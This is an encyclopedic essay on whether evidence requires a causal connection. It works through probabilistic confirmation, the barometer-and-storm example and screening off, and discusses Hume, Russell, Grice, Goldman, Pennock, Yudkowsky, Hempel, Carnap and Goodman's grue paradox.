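# Whether evidence is possible without causation

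## What the question asks

In epistemology, evidence is whatever gives a person some reason to think a claim true. Much everyday evidence is caused by the thing it is evidence of. A footprint, for example, is evidence of a walker because a walker made it. Some philosophers generalise from such cases and hold that one fact can support a belief about another only if the two are causally linked, or only for a reasoner who can think in causal terms. Others hold that support depends on probability or logic, so if two things reliably occur together, each is evidence of the other, whatever the reason.

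The dispute concerns ampliative inferences, whose conclusions go beyond what their premises guarantee. If Jonquil is younger than Sylvester, then Sylvester is older than Jonquil, and we need no theory of causes to see this. That inference is not ampliative. *Probability and Inductive Logic* (Eagle 2023) gives an ampliative example, in which geologists find ripple marks in vertical layers of rock far from any coast and infer that a shallow sea once lay there. The marks do not guarantee that there was a sea, since some other process might have made them, but they plainly count in favour of it. The question is what this counting in favour consists in.

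### Evidence, confirmation and likelihood

Police officers call a bloodied knife evidence, but philosophers mostly use the word for facts, such as the fact that the suspect's blood is on the knife. Eagle accordingly treats "smoke is evidence of fire" as shorthand for the claim that the presence of smoke is evidence for the presence of fire. Evidence in this sense need not be proof. The blood supports the hypothesis that the suspect is the murderer, but the suspect may still be innocent.

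Confirmation is a technical term for this kind of support, and it is weaker than the everyday sense of the word. P(h) is the probability of a hypothesis h, and P(h|e) is its probability given the evidence e, which is the probability of h and e together divided by the probability of e. The evidence confirms h if P(h|e) is greater than P(h), even if h remains improbable.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Confirmation* (2013) illustrates the difference with a test for a rare disease. Suppose, to use invented numbers, that one person in 1,000 has the disease and the test is positive for 99% of the ill and 5% of the healthy. Among 100,000 people, 99 of the 100 ill people and 4,995 of the 99,900 healthy people test positive. Someone who tests positive therefore has a 99 in 5,094 chance of being ill, or just under 2%. The result makes the disease about nineteen times more probable, so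 it confirms the hypothesis that the patient is ill, even though the patient is still almost certainly well.

The 99% in this example is a likelihood, the probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true, written P(e|h). In ordinary speech, people often confuse it with P(h|e), the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, which here is under 2%. The two are related by P(h|e)/P(h) = P(e|h)/P(e), where P(e) is a weighted average of the probabilities of e if h is true and if h is false. So e confirms h exactly when e is more probable if h is true than if h is false, as a positive test is (99% against 5%).

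It also follows that confirmation is symmetric, meaning that if e raises the probability of h, then h raises the probability of e. Causation typically is not symmetric. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Probabilistic Causation* (1997) illustrates this contrast with smoking, which causes lung cancer, although lung cancer does not cause people to smoke.

None of this settles whether a rise in probability is enough for evidence. The philosopher Peter Achinstein thinks it is not. Learning that the Olympic champion Mark Spitz has gone swimming raises the probability that he has just drowned, but Achinstein thinks it is hardly evidence that he has. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Evidence* (2006) reports this example and notes that the probabilistic account of evidence has been more popular with philosophers of science than with traditional epistemologists.

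### Causal connection and common cause

Two events are independent when the probability that both happen is the product of their separate probabilities. They are correlated when that probability is higher or lower than the product. Correlation is a fact about frequencies or probabilities, and a causal connection may or may not explain it.

A narrow definition of causal connection would make it easy to refute the claim that evidence requires causation, but the usual definition is broad. In *Causal inference and the metaphysics of causation*, Papineau (2025) counts two things as causally linked if one causes the other or a third thing causes both, whether directly or through intermediate steps. This definition excludes pairs that share only an effect. For example, anxiety and excess weight may both raise blood pressure, but that does not link them causally.

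Evidence can run along any of these links. With the footprint it runs from effect back to cause. It can also run forward, as when a person who remembers a fire in the grate last night concludes that smoke was coming out of the chimney. In the third case, two effects of a common cause are evidence for each other. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach gave the example of a travelling theatre troupe whose leading man and leading lady usually eat together, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reichenbach's Common Cause Principle* (2020) adds numbers. The food is bad on 10% of nights. Each actor falls ill with probability 0.8 after bad food and 0.1 otherwise, which comes to 0.17 overall. If the illnesses were independent, both actors would be ill on about 2.9% of nights, but both are ill on 7.3%.

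So a manager who hears that the leading lady is ill should raise the probability that the leading man is ill too, from 0.17 to about 0.43. Neither actor has infected the other. (Reichenbach went on to propose, as a general principle, that correlations always come from causal connections.)

### The barometer and the storm

The standard example in this literature is a barometer, and it is worth working through in full. Suppose that atmospheric pressure is low on 25% of days. The barometer falls on 90% of low-pressure days and, being imperfect, on 10% of the others. Storms come on 80% of low-pressure days and on 5% of the others. Suppose also that the barometer has no effect on the weather, and that its errors have nothing to do with storms. Over 8,000 days, about twenty-two years, the expected numbers are these:

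| Pressure | Barometer | Days | Days with a storm | Share |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Low | Falls | 1,800 | 1,440 | 80% |
| Low | Does not fall | 200 | 160 | 80% |
| Not low | Falls | 600 | 30 | 5% |
| Not low | Does not fall | 5,400 | 270 | 5% |

Storms come on 1,900 of the 8,000 days, so the probability of a storm on a day we know nothing about is 0.2375. The barometer falls on 2,400 days, and 1,470 of those bring a storm, so the probability of a storm when the barometer falls is 0.6125. We can also calculate this from the probability of low pressure, which rises from 0.25 to 0.225/0.30 = 0.75 when the barometer falls. The probability of a storm is then 0.75 × 0.8 + 0.25 × 0.05 = 0.6125. If the barometer does not fall, the probability of a storm drops to a little under 0.08.

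By the definition above, a falling barometer strongly confirms a storm, but it does not cause one. If somebody tampered with the barometer every morning to make it fall, storms would still occur on 23.75% of days. Low pressure causes both the fall and the storm, and the barometer is useful because it indicates the pressure.

The last column of the table shows that once a forecaster knows the pressure is low, the probability of a storm is 0.8 whether or not the barometer has fallen. If she knows the pressure is not low, the probability is 0.05 either way. Philosophers say that the pressure screens off the barometer from the storm, meaning that once the pressure is known, learning about the barometer no longer changes the probability of a storm. Similarly, in the troupe, the state of the food screens off one actor's illness from the other's.

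Screening off occurs in causal chains as well as with common causes. In a chain, an intermediate step screens off an earlier cause from a later effect. Among people who already have HIV, those who caught it through unprotected sex are no more likely to develop AIDS than those who caught it another way, because unprotected sex leads to AIDS only through the infection. A pattern of screening off is therefore not enough by itself to establish which way the causal arrows run.

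Both sides of the dispute can accept everything in this example. It refutes only the crude claim that evidence must be a cause or an effect of what it is evidence for, which hardly anybody who accepts the broad definition of a causal connection would defend. The two sides disagree about why the fallen barometer is evidence of a storm. One side says it is evidence because low pressure causes both the barometer's fall and the storm. The other says it is evidence because it raises the probability of a storm from 0.2375 to 0.6125, and that this rise would be just as good a reason to expect a storm if it had no causal explanation.

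### Three theses that are easy to confuse

"Evidence requires causation" can mean at least three things.

1. The causal requirement: evidence must have a causal connection, out in the world, with the fact it is evidence for.
2. The conceptual requirement: a reasoner must have the concept of cause in order to use evidence at all.
3. The belief requirement: a reasoner must have a justified belief about the particular connection, for instance that low pressure makes barometers fall and brings storms.

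The belief requirement entails the conceptual requirement, since nobody can believe that one thing causes another without some concept of causation. Neither entails the causal requirement, because a justified belief can be false.

A thermometer hanging outside an empty house meets only the causal requirement. Warm air makes the mercury expand, so the height of the column is evidence of the temperature, but the thermometer has no concepts or beliefs. One could fairly object that it does not *have* evidence of anything. The word "evidence" has two uses, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy separates with a medical example. Koplik spots are a reliable sign of measles, and they were so before any doctor had noticed. They are evidence in the sense of an indicator, which does not depend on what anyone knows. But a person who has never heard of the connection would be unreasonable to grow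 more confident of measles on seeing the spots. For that person, the spots are not yet evidence in the normative sense, which is evidence that makes a belief more reasonable.

The causal requirement is most naturally a claim about indicators, while the other two concern what a reasoner needs before an indicator can justify anything. The doctor in the Koplik spots example clearly needs some background belief, but the example doesn't settle which one. It could be that measles causes the spots, or only that the two occur together, and the correlation might support the diagnosis just as well without a causal explanation.

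An infant who has learned that footsteps in the hall come before milk may stop crying at the sound. The footsteps and the milk share a cause, a parent's decision to feed the child, so the causal requirement holds. The infant has no justified belief about that connection. It may have the concept of cause, since even young children seem to organise what they know by cause and effect, according to the encyclopedia entry *Causation*. But the example only requires that a creature could learn the pairing without the concept. Defenders of the conceptual requirement can still reply that such a creature is only responding to a stimulus, as a thermometer does in a simpler way, and is not using evidence.

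A meteorologist who watches a working barometer satisfies all three requirements. She has the concept of cause, she knows how pressure works, and the instrument does respond to the pressure. If a colleague tampered with the barometer this morning without her knowledge and made it fall, she would still have the concept, and her belief about the instrument would be as well justified as it was yesterday, but nothing would connect the reading with the weather. It would be reasonable for her to expect a storm. Whether she would have *evidence* of one depends on which thesis is correct and on how the word is being used.

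Her neighbour has kept a log of barometer readings and storms for twenty-two years and has never wondered why they match. The two are causally connected, and he has the concept of cause, but he has no belief about how they are related. If his log entitles him to expect a storm with probability 0.61, the belief requirement is false, though the causal requirement could still be true.

Goldman's (1967) *A Causal Theory of Knowing* draws a related distinction in the theory of knowledge. Goldman held that to know something by inference, a person must have a belief that is causally connected to the fact, and must have correctly reconstructed the important links in that connection. In one of his examples, a volcano erupts and somebody clears away all the lava. A century later, a man who knows nothing of the eruption scatters lava about to suggest one. A traveller who sees it and infers an eruption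 is right, but the eruption did not cause the belief. In another example, a newspaper misprints a true report so that it denies the fact, and a reader who overlooks the word "not" ends up believing the truth. The causal chain is unbroken, but the reader has misunderstood it. Goldman concluded that neither the traveller nor the reader has knowledge.

His theory was about knowledge, however, and a person can have evidence for something without knowing it. He also gave up the theory. The seminar handout *An Application in Epistemology* (2021) dates his change of mind to 1976 and says that causal theories of knowledge have virtually no defenders today. That history does not settle whether evidence needs a causal connection, since evidence is a weaker notion than knowledge and the demand on it is also weaker.

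### The main positions

On the causal view, a fact supports a belief about the world only through causal connections or an understanding of them. This idea goes back to the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume, who held that our habits of inference rest on the causal patterns we meet in experience.

Neither the probabilistic view nor the logical view of evidence requires causation. On the probabilistic view, support consists entirely of probability relations, such as P(h|e) > P(h). On the logical view, support depends on the logical form of the evidence and the hypothesis, so a white swan supports "all swans are white" because it is an instance of the generalisation.

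On the explanatory view, as on the causal view, something must link evidence and hypothesis, but that link is explanation, which need not be causal. For example, Socrates' death explains why Xanthippe became a widow, though it did not cause her widowhood in the way the hemlock caused his death.

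## The case that evidence needs a causal connection

### Going beyond memory and the senses

In *An Enquiry Concerning Human Understanding* (first published in 1748), Hume argues that only the relation of cause and effect takes us beyond memory and the senses to other matters of fact. He sets aside what he calls relations of ideas, such as the theorems of geometry, because thought alone can establish them. Three times five would equal half of thirty whatever the universe contained. Thought alone cannot establish matters of fact, because their contraries are always possible. "The sun will not rise tomorrow" contains no contradiction, so nobody can refute it just by thinking.

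Hume supports this with examples. A man believes that his friend is in France because he has received a letter from him or knows that he had resolved to go. Someone who finds a watch on a desert island concludes that people have been there, and someone who hears intelligent talk in the dark concludes that another person is present. The letter is an effect of the friend's being in France, while the resolution is one of its causes, so evidence can be either a cause or an effect of what it supports. Hume also allows for common causes. Heat and light are "collateral effects of fire", and we may infer one from the other. His relation of cause and effect is therefore about as broad as Papineau's, and it covers the barometer case.

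A few examples cannot rule out exceptions, but Hume also gives a reason. He says we always suppose some connection between the fact we have and the fact we infer, and "Were there nothing to bind them together, the inference would be entirely precarious." This seems right, but it shows only that inference needs some connection, and Hume's opponents think a dependable correlation is enough.

Hume's account of how we learn about causes gives those opponents some support. He argues that nobody can discover a cause by reason alone. Adam, with perfect reason but no experience, could not have told from the transparency of water that it would suffocate him. We learn such things only by finding that objects are "constantly conjoined". If so, the conjunction of fire and heat has to count as a reason for something before we know that fire causes heat. One might answer that, for Hume, finding two things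 constantly conjoined and finding that one causes the other are the same discovery, but then a perfect barometer, which always falls before a storm, would count as causing the storm.

Hume went on to doubt whether reason can justify even causal inferences. In *Hume's Sceptical Doubts concerning Induction*, Millican finds a major gap in that argument because Hume does not address the possibility that mathematical reasoning about probability could give induction a rational foundation. Millican calls this possibility highly questionable, but while it remains open, Hume has not shown that only cause and effect lets us infer anything beyond what we sense.

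### What science assumes about causes

Bertrand Russell returned to the problem in *Human Knowledge* (1948), where he asked what we must know, besides particular observed facts, for scientific inferences to be valid. He answered with five postulates. According to *Causal Knowledge is Primitive for Russell* (2012), a blog post that quotes the book, he said that all of them "involve the concept of 'cause'". He restated them in *My Philosophical Development* (1959), where he also explained why observation and induction are not enough.

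Induction here means inferring that all As are Bs from the fact that many As have been Bs. Russell held that such inferences, even from true premises, lead to false conclusions more often than to true ones, so something must separate the promising generalisations from the rest. He drew on the economist John Maynard Keynes, who had found two conditions under which the probability of a generalisation approaches certainty as favourable instances accumulate. The generalisation must have a probability above zero before we see any instances, and if it is false, the probability of an unbroken run of favourable instances must approach zero as the run gets longer.

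The probability of a generalisation after a run of favourable instances depends on its probability beforehand. Let p be the probability beforehand, and q the probability of the whole run if the generalisation is false. The probability afterwards is p/(p + (1 − p)q). Suppose p is 0.01, and each new A has a 90% chance of being a B even if the generalisation is false. Then fifty favourable instances raise the probability from 1% to about 66%, and a hundred raise it to more than 99%. If p is zero, the generalisation's probability stays at zero however many favourable instances there are.

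Russell designed his postulates to supply p, by giving certain generalisations, and not others, a probability above zero in advance. In the 1959 version they are:

1. Quasi-permanence. Given any event, there is very often a similar event close by at a neighbouring time. This licenses our belief in things and persons that last.
2. Separable causal lines. We can often form a series of events such that one or two members tell us something about all the others. Light and sound waves are Russell's examples. This licenses inferences from partial knowledge, without which we would have to know the whole universe before we could know anything.
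3. Spatio-temporal continuity. If one event causes another at a distance, there are intermediate links. This licenses the belief that something passes between a speaker and a hearer.
4. The structural postulate. When events of similar structure lie around a centre, they usually all descend from an event of the same structure at the centre. This licenses a theatre audience's belief that they all heard one speech.
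5. Analogy. If A seems to cause B wherever we can observe both, then where we can observe only one of them, the other is probably there too. This licenses belief in other people's minds.

Russell gives a simple example of such reasoning in the same chapter. One man reads aloud from a book while another takes dictation, and the written words match the printed ones. Russell thought it would be absurd to deny a causal connection between the print, the sounds the reader makes, the sounds the writer hears and the words he writes. Ink and sound have little in common, but each medium preserves the same structure, so someone who finds the dictated page can learn from it what the book contains.

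Russell claimed only that each postulate had some probability, and he had little confidence in his exact wording. He did not think that anyone could prove them. According to *Russell and Logical Empiricism* (2020), *Human Knowledge* defends scientific realism on the basis of postulates that experience cannot justify. Russell accepted the consequence: "Either, therefore, we know something independently of experience, or science is moonshine". He traced the habit of inference to animals. An animal smells something and expects food, and it would die if its expectations were usually wrong. This explains why creatures like us would have roughly reliable expectations, but Russell admitted that it was a poor argument against a determined sceptic.

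His remaining defence was that the postulates and the beliefs they license support one another. He wrote that two facts and a causal principle connecting them may be more probable together than any one of the three. Taken literally, this is a mistake, because a conjunction is never more probable than any of its parts. He presumably meant that each of the three becomes more probable given the other two. Wheeler and Scheines develop a related idea in *Coherence and Confirmation Through Causation*, using modern probability theory. They argue that whether coherent evidence gives a hypothesis more support depends on the causal relations among the evidence and the hypothesis.

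Russell's argument gives the causal view only limited support. His postulates concern what a reasoner must be able to assume, so they bear mostly on the reasoner's concepts and beliefs and less on whether a causal connection must actually exist. His argument also keeps the probabilistic method, since the causal assumptions supply a starting probability to which Keynes's formula is then applied. And two of the postulates, quasi-permanence and separable causal lines, do not contain the word "cause" in Russell's 1959 statements of them, which describe only patterns in which events tend to occur. Russell even defined a causal line as a series of events in which any one allows us to infer something about its neighbours. If that is what a causal line is, then "inference needs causal lines" is true by definition, and a defender of the probabilistic view can accept it.

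### Seeing the clock

Most chains of evidence begin with an observation, so the causal view would be much stronger if observation itself were causal. Grice (1961), in *The Causal Theory of Perception*, argues that it is. Suppose it looks to a man as if there is a clock on the shelf, and there really is a clock there, in front of his eyes. Grice argues that this isn't enough for him to see the clock, because an expert might be producing the impression by stimulating his brain or using something like post-hypnotic suggestion. If the impression stayed the same when somebody took the clock away, we would say that he had not been seeing it, because the clock played no part in producing the impression.

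In Grice's other example, a person seems to see a pillar at a certain distance, and a pillar of just that kind stands there. Unknown to the person, a mirror stands in between and reflects a different, similar pillar. The person sees the reflected pillar, not the one behind the mirror, and the obvious explanation is that only the reflected pillar affects how things look to them. In *Causality and Perception*, McGinn calls an experience without the right causal link to its object a "veridical hallucination". He finds the causal condition very plausible because of such cases, although he suspects that the theory needs amending.

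On this view, the causal condition is necessary but not sufficient. The sun and the observer's own eyes also help cause the impression of the clock, and the observer does not see them. The philosopher H. H. Price had suggested that perhaps we see only those causes that affect some of our visual impressions and not others. Changing the clock would alter only some of the observer's impressions, whereas changing the sun would alter all of them. Grice's counterexample is a dark night on which a separate torch lights each of several objects. Tampering with one torch changes the look of only one object, but the torch may be out of sight. He ends by defining the right kind of causal link through examples, such as the way a hand in good light makes it look as if there is a hand there, and leaves the details to specialists.

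Grice's test is whether the impression of the clock would have stayed the same without the clock. David Lewis built a theory on that idea in *Veridical Hallucination and Prosthetic Vision* (1980). For Lewis, a person sees if the scene causes a matching visual experience as part of a pattern in which many other scenes would each have produced a different, matching experience. An artificial eye could meet this condition as well as a natural one.

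Lewis also described a case of causation without tracking. A man with healthy eyes looks at a scene, which causes his experience in the normal way, but a censor would give him the same experience if the scene were any different. The censor never has to act, yet Lewis concluded that the man does not see, because he could not have noticed any difference in the scene. If Lewis is right, an unbroken causal chain is not enough for observation.

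Dudley Shapere extended the causal account to scientific instruments in *The Concept of Observation in Science and Philosophy* (1982). He asked why astrophysicists talked of directly observing the centre of the sun. The sun's matter absorbs and re-emits light from the core for something like a hundred thousand years before it escapes, so the light that reaches us carries information about the surface rather than the core. Neutrinos, particles that pass through almost everything, come straight from the core and reach us in about eight minutes. The chemist Raymond Davis detected them with a huge tank of cleaning fluid in a South Dakota gold mine, where an occasional neutrino turned a chlorine atom into radioactive argon. Shapere proposed that we directly observe a thing when information travels from it, without interference, to a suitable receptor. The receptor need not be an eye, but there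 must be a causal path to it from the thing observed.

A causal connection can exist without a correct belief about it. Davis found only about a third of the neutrinos that theory predicted. Physicists later discovered that neutrinos change type on the way, and his tank responded to just one type. Neutrinos from the sun were reaching the tank, but for three decades physicists did not know enough about what happened on the way to interpret the result correctly.

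None of this shows by itself that evidence must be causal, because people have evidence of many things they do not observe. The man in Grice's example does not know about the expert, so it is reasonable for him to believe that there is a clock on the shelf. But his impression is a bad indicator of clocks, because he would have had it even without a clock there. The barometer that somebody tampered with is also a bad indicator. This supports the causal requirement only if "evidence" means an indicator.

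### Knowledge by inference

Goldman's 1967 theory extends the causal idea from perception to inference. It covers only empirical knowledge, and it requires an "appropriate" causal connection between the fact and the belief. Goldman explained "appropriate" by example, much as Grice did. *An Application in Epistemology* illustrates why the word is needed with a man who falls downstairs and hits his head. The blow scrambles his brain and makes him form all sorts of wild beliefs, one of which is that he has just hit his head. That belief is true and the blow caused it, but being caused in this way does not make it knowledge.

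Goldman's theory allows two patterns of inference. In the direct pattern, the fact causes the evidence, as when a traveller who knows how lava forms sees some and infers an eruption. In the common-cause pattern, the fact and the belief have the same cause, as when someone sees a fire in the grate and infers that smoke is coming from the chimney. The smoke does not cause the belief, but the fire causes both.

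Goldman uses the common-cause pattern to answer the objection that his theory rules out knowledge of the future because future events cannot cause present beliefs. But the pattern may connect too much, since the Big Bang is presumably a common cause of nearly everything. Goldman would reply that his theory requires the believer to reconstruct the important causal links, and hardly anyone has done so from the Big Bang to a belief about smoke.

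General facts are harder for a causal account to handle. We know that all humans are mortal, but that general fact does not seem to cause anyone's belief, although particular deaths do. Goldman proposed that a fact can inherit causal powers through logic: if x is logically related to y, and y causes z, then x causes z. The handout shows that this fails. "I dropped the chalk, and there are infinitely many primes" entails "I dropped the chalk", and dropping the chalk caused it to break. Goldman's principle would therefore make the whole conjunction a cause of the break, even though the primes had nothing to do with it. Any causal requirement on evidence faces the same difficulty with general facts, because scientists often want evidence for general laws.

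Although Goldman gave the theory up, philosophers still use something like it outside epistemology to argue that we could not know about numbers or moral facts that cause nothing. An easily overlooked requirement of the theory is important for the theory of evidence. Goldman required the knower's premises to "genuinely confirm" the conclusion very highly, whether by deduction or by induction. He did not explain confirmation in causal terms, so someone could accept all of his theory of knowledge and still hold that confirmation is a matter of probability.

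### Evidence as an effect

In his dissertation, *Causally Licensed Inference and the Confirmation Relation* (1991), Robert Pennock proposed that a fact E counts as evidence of a hypothesis H exactly when H causes E, directly or through intermediate steps.

Pennock defined evidence this way partly to escape two well-known paradoxes. "All ravens are black" is logically equivalent to "everything that is not black is not a raven". A white shoe is an instance of the second sentence. If instances support generalisations and equivalent sentences share their support, the shoe is evidence that all ravens are black. On Pennock's definition it is not, because whatever makes ravens black plays no part in making the shoe white.

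The other paradox, from the philosopher Nelson Goodman, uses an invented colour word. A thing is "grue" if somebody examines it before some future date and it is green, or if nobody does and it is blue. Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue, so the instances seem to support "all emeralds are grue" just as well as "all emeralds are green". Pennock (1998), in *Evidential Relevance and the Grue Paradox*, argues that a causal notion of relevance can settle which hypothesis the instances support. This is appealing because an emerald's chemistry makes it green, while the date of an examination does not affect its colour.

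Pennock (2004), in *Bayesianism, Ravens, and Evidential Relevance*, thinks that probability cannot replace causal connection in an account of evidence. He criticises two probabilistic treatments of the ravens paradox and argues that, if relevance is just a relation between probabilities, any datum can be relevant to any hypothesis. He concludes that the probabilistic relation is neither necessary nor sufficient for evidence.

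The definition suits the scientific cases in the dissertation. In one, the geologist Richard Oldham discovered the earth's internal structure after noticing that earthquake waves reached the far side of the globe later than expected. The delay was evidence of a core because the core slowed the waves. Fossils as evidence of evolution, and traces of whatever killed the dinosaurs, fit the definition in the same way. Pennock also claims to explain why people regard controlled experiments as the hallmark of science, and an experimenter who varies one factor and holds the rest fixed does find out what that factor produces.

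However, the definition fails for the barometer. For a fall in the barometer this morning to be evidence of a storm this evening, the storm would have to cause the fall. It does not, because the fall comes first and low pressure causes both. Strictly read, the definition implies that a falling barometer is no evidence of a storm, no matter how much it raises the probability of one.

On this definition, the low pressure is not evidence of a storm either, because it is a cause of the storm, not an effect. A forecaster who measured the pressure perfectly could give the right probability of a storm and still have no evidence of one. For the same reason, the resolution of Hume's traveller to go to France is not evidence that he will go, and Goldman's fire is not evidence of smoke. The definition excludes all predictions from causes and all inferences from one effect of a common cause to another.

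A defender of the causal requirement could divide forecasting into two steps. We first take the falling barometer as evidence of the low pressure that caused it, then work out what the low pressure is likely to do. Only the first step, from effect back to cause, would involve evidence. This view is coherent and partly fits ordinary usage, since it sounds odd to call a fire evidence of smoke. But the forecaster wants to know how confident to be about the storm, and she can't work that out from the first step alone. Later versions of the requirement also allow evidence that shares a cause with what it supports, as Hume already had.

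### From shoelaces to beliefs

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who writes about rationality and artificial intelligence, gives a broader account in *What Is Evidence?* (2007). He says evidence is an event "entangled, by links of cause and effect", with whatever one wants to know about. He means that causal links put the two in correlated states, which he distinguishes from entanglement in physics.

His example is a walker who notices an untied shoelace. Sunlight bounces off the lace, and some of it enters the walker's pupils and hits the retina, where its energy triggers nerve impulses. The impulses travel to the visual areas of the brain, which build a three-dimensional model and recognise it as an untied lace. The walker now believes the lace is untied, and at every stage the result depended on the state of the lace. If the walker tells a friend over the phone, the causal chain grows longer, and the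 friend's belief also depends on the lace.

A causal chain is not enough for evidence, because the effect must also differ for different states of the thing in question. Yudkowsky illustrates this with a machine that beeps when somebody enters the winning lottery numbers, but also when they enter losing ones. Entering the winning numbers causes a beep, but the beep is no guide to whether the numbers will win. Similarly, light from the shoelace warms a rock slightly without leaving a usable trace of whether the lace was tied, but it does leave one on photographic film.

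The beeping machine is also a problem for the other half of Pennock's definition, which counts every causal consequence of H as evidence of H. Pennock could reply that the winning numbers do not cause the beep. He defends an analysis on which a cause is both necessary and sufficient for its effect, and the winning numbers are not necessary for the beep, since losing numbers set it off too. But this reply depends on a demanding view of causation.

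Yudkowsky also offers a technical version of his definition, which requires mutual information between the evidence and the target. Mutual information measures how much learning one thing reduces uncertainty about another, on average, and it is zero exactly when the two are independent. For the barometer and the storm in the table of 8,000 days, it is about 0.23 bits. The initial uncertainty about the storm is about 0.79 bits, so the barometer removes a little under a third of it. The calculation uses only the probabilities of the four combinations of fall and storm, so the answer would be the same if those probabilities held but nothing linked barometers with the weather. The technical version therefore belongs to the probabilistic view. Yudkowsky's position is causal because he also assumes that causal links produce the correlation.

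He concludes that people should give up any belief they would have held whatever the facts were, because to say that a belief is not entangled with reality is to say that it is not accurate. This is slightly too strong, since a lucky guess can be accurate. Someone who learns that a belief is unconnected with the facts has lost any reason to think it true, but has not learned that it is false.

### The argument in premises

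Grice's clock and Yudkowsky's shoelace both suggest the following argument, which is probably the best general case for the causal requirement.

1. If a belief would be the same whatever the facts were, it cannot track the facts, and whatever it rests on is not evidence for it.
2. Only a causal connection can make a belief about the world vary with the facts.
3. So whatever a belief rests on is evidence for it only if a causal connection links it with the facts.

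The argument does not cover mathematical beliefs, which Hume and Goldman also excluded. Most opponents can accept premise 1, at least in a probabilistic form. On their own view, e confirms h only if e is more probable when h is true than when h is false, and the lottery machine's beep does not meet this condition.

Opponents of the argument deny premise 2. They hold that two things can vary together even if neither causes the other and they have no common cause, and that someone who knows about the pattern can use one as evidence of the other. Reichenbach's principle that correlations always come from causal connections would rule out such correlations, so much of the dispute is about whether that principle is true.

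There is also a more direct defence of premise 2. The neighbour has logged barometer readings and storms for twenty-two years. If nothing connected the two, the match in his log would be a coincidence, and a past coincidence is no reason to expect another tomorrow. The defender says the neighbour is entitled to his forecast only because low pressure has been producing the pattern and will go on producing it.

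That is a serious point, but it shows only that he needs a pattern he can count on to continue. Causes are the most familiar explanation for why a pattern continues, but the defender of premise 2 has to show that they are the only one. A single dependable correlation without a cause would refute that claim.

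## The case that logic or probability is enough

A causal chain may exist without providing any evidence, as the lottery machine's beep shows, so causal theorists need something besides causation to explain when one fact supports another. Their opponents think support consists entirely of this additional element. Some have tried to explain it with logic and others with probability.

### Support as a matter of form

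In 1945 the philosopher Carl Hempel proposed defining confirmation by the logical form of sentences, much as logicians define validity. He began with the philosopher Jean Nicod's rule that instances support generalisations. He added that logically equivalent sentences are supported by the same evidence, which is hard to deny because such sentences are true in exactly the same circumstances.

Together these assumptions produce the raven paradox, in which a white shoe supports the claim that all ravens are black. A person would then be able to gather evidence about the colour of ravens without observing any.

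Hempel's finished theory gives the same result. Roughly, evidence about certain objects confirms a hypothesis if it guarantees that the hypothesis would be true in a world containing only those objects. All ravens are black in a world that contains only a black raven, and also in a world that contains only a white shoe, since that world has no ravens.

Hempel accepted this result and thought it looked absurd only because we bring in things we already know. He used the example that all sodium salts burn yellow. Suppose a chemist holds an unknown substance in a flame, sees no yellow, and later finds that the substance contains no sodium. The claim has passed a test that it could have failed. If she instead tests something she already knows is ice, she could not find a counterexample, so the result doesn't support the claim.

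That seems right, but it contradicts Hempel's own theory. Fitelson and Hawthorne, in *How Bayesian Confirmation Theory Handles the Paradox of the Ravens*, point out that on his theory, if evidence confirms a hypothesis in the absence of background knowledge, it confirms it whatever else we know. So if a non-black non-raven supports the raven hypothesis for someone who knows nothing, it must also support it for someone who already knew the object was a shoe. A probabilistic theory avoids this problem, because the same evidence can raise the probability of a hypothesis given some background knowledge and leave it unchanged given other background knowledge.

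Background knowledge can even turn an instance into evidence against a generalisation. The statistician I. J. Good imagined we know that there are either 100 black ravens, no ravens of any other colour and a million other birds, or 1,000 black ravens, one white raven and a million other birds. We pick a bird at random and it is a black raven. That is about ten times more likely in the second case, so the black raven is evidence that not all ravens are black. Hempel replied that his theory was about support without any such background knowledge, but we always have some.

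Rudolf Carnap, in *Logical Foundations of Probability* (1950), tried to derive numerical degrees of support from logic. He imagined a simple language and listed every complete description of the world that the language allows. With three ravens and the single predicate "black", there are eight descriptions, from BBB (all black) to NNN (none black). He gave each description a weight. The support that evidence e gives to hypothesis h is the total weight of the descriptions on which both are true, divided by the total weight of those on which e is true.

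Whether seeing black ravens makes the next one more likely to be black depends on the weights. If all eight descriptions have the same weight, then seeing two black ravens leaves BBB and BBN equally probable. The third raven has a probability of 1/2 of being black, just as it had before we looked, so nobody with these weights would learn from experience. Carnap's favoured measure instead gives equal weight to each of the four possible *numbers* of black ravens. BBB is the only way to have three, so it gets 1/4. There are three ways to have two, so BBN gets 1/12. After two black ravens, the probability that the third is black is (1/4)/(1/4 + 1/12) = 3/4.

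This is a much more sensible answer, but logic does not require it. Carnap himself later described a continuum of measures, which differ in how quickly experience changes the probabilities they assign.

### Emeralds, ravens and causes

Goodman's "grue" raises a problem for any theory of evidence that uses only the form of sentences. Something is grue if it is green and examined before a certain date, or blue and not examined before then. Suppose that all emeralds are either green or blue, and that our language's only colour words are "green" and "grue". Every emerald examined so far is both green and grue. For an emerald that nobody will examine before the date, there are two hypotheses: it is green and not grue, or it is grue and not green. If we swap the two words throughout, the evidence stays the same and the hypotheses change places. The theory therefore gives no reason to prefer either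 hypothesis.

Goodman discussed only a few theories of confirmation, but Titelbaum (2010) proves a general result in *Not Enough There There*. Whenever the evidence neither entails nor rules out the hypotheses, we can build a language in which a swap like this one exchanges them and leaves the evidence unchanged. So no purely formal relation of support goes beyond entailment, which defeats the logical view as Hempel and Carnap conceived it.

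Goodman's own solution was that "green" is better entrenched in our language than "grue", because people have used it successfully in many past predictions. Pennock's solution appeals to what causes an emerald's colour. *A Neglected Response to the Paradoxes of Confirmation* makes a similar argument. It splits each hypothesis into a part about observed emeralds and a part about unobserved ones. The observations plainly support the first part, but they support the second only if we suppose that something in emeralds makes them the colour they are.

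This explains why we generalise at all, but not why we should generalise to "green". The hypothesis that something in emeralds makes them grue is also causal and fits the same observations. To reject it, we must already believe that dates don't affect the colour of stones, which we learned by generalising from experience. Titelbaum argues that this kind of circle is unavoidable for anyone who thinks that evidence favours some hypotheses over others independently of who is considering it. We need evidence to find out which properties are special, but we can't tell what the evidence favours until we know which they are. Pennock claims to have solved grue only as a problem about evidential relevance, and allows that it may be intractable as a version of the problem of induction.

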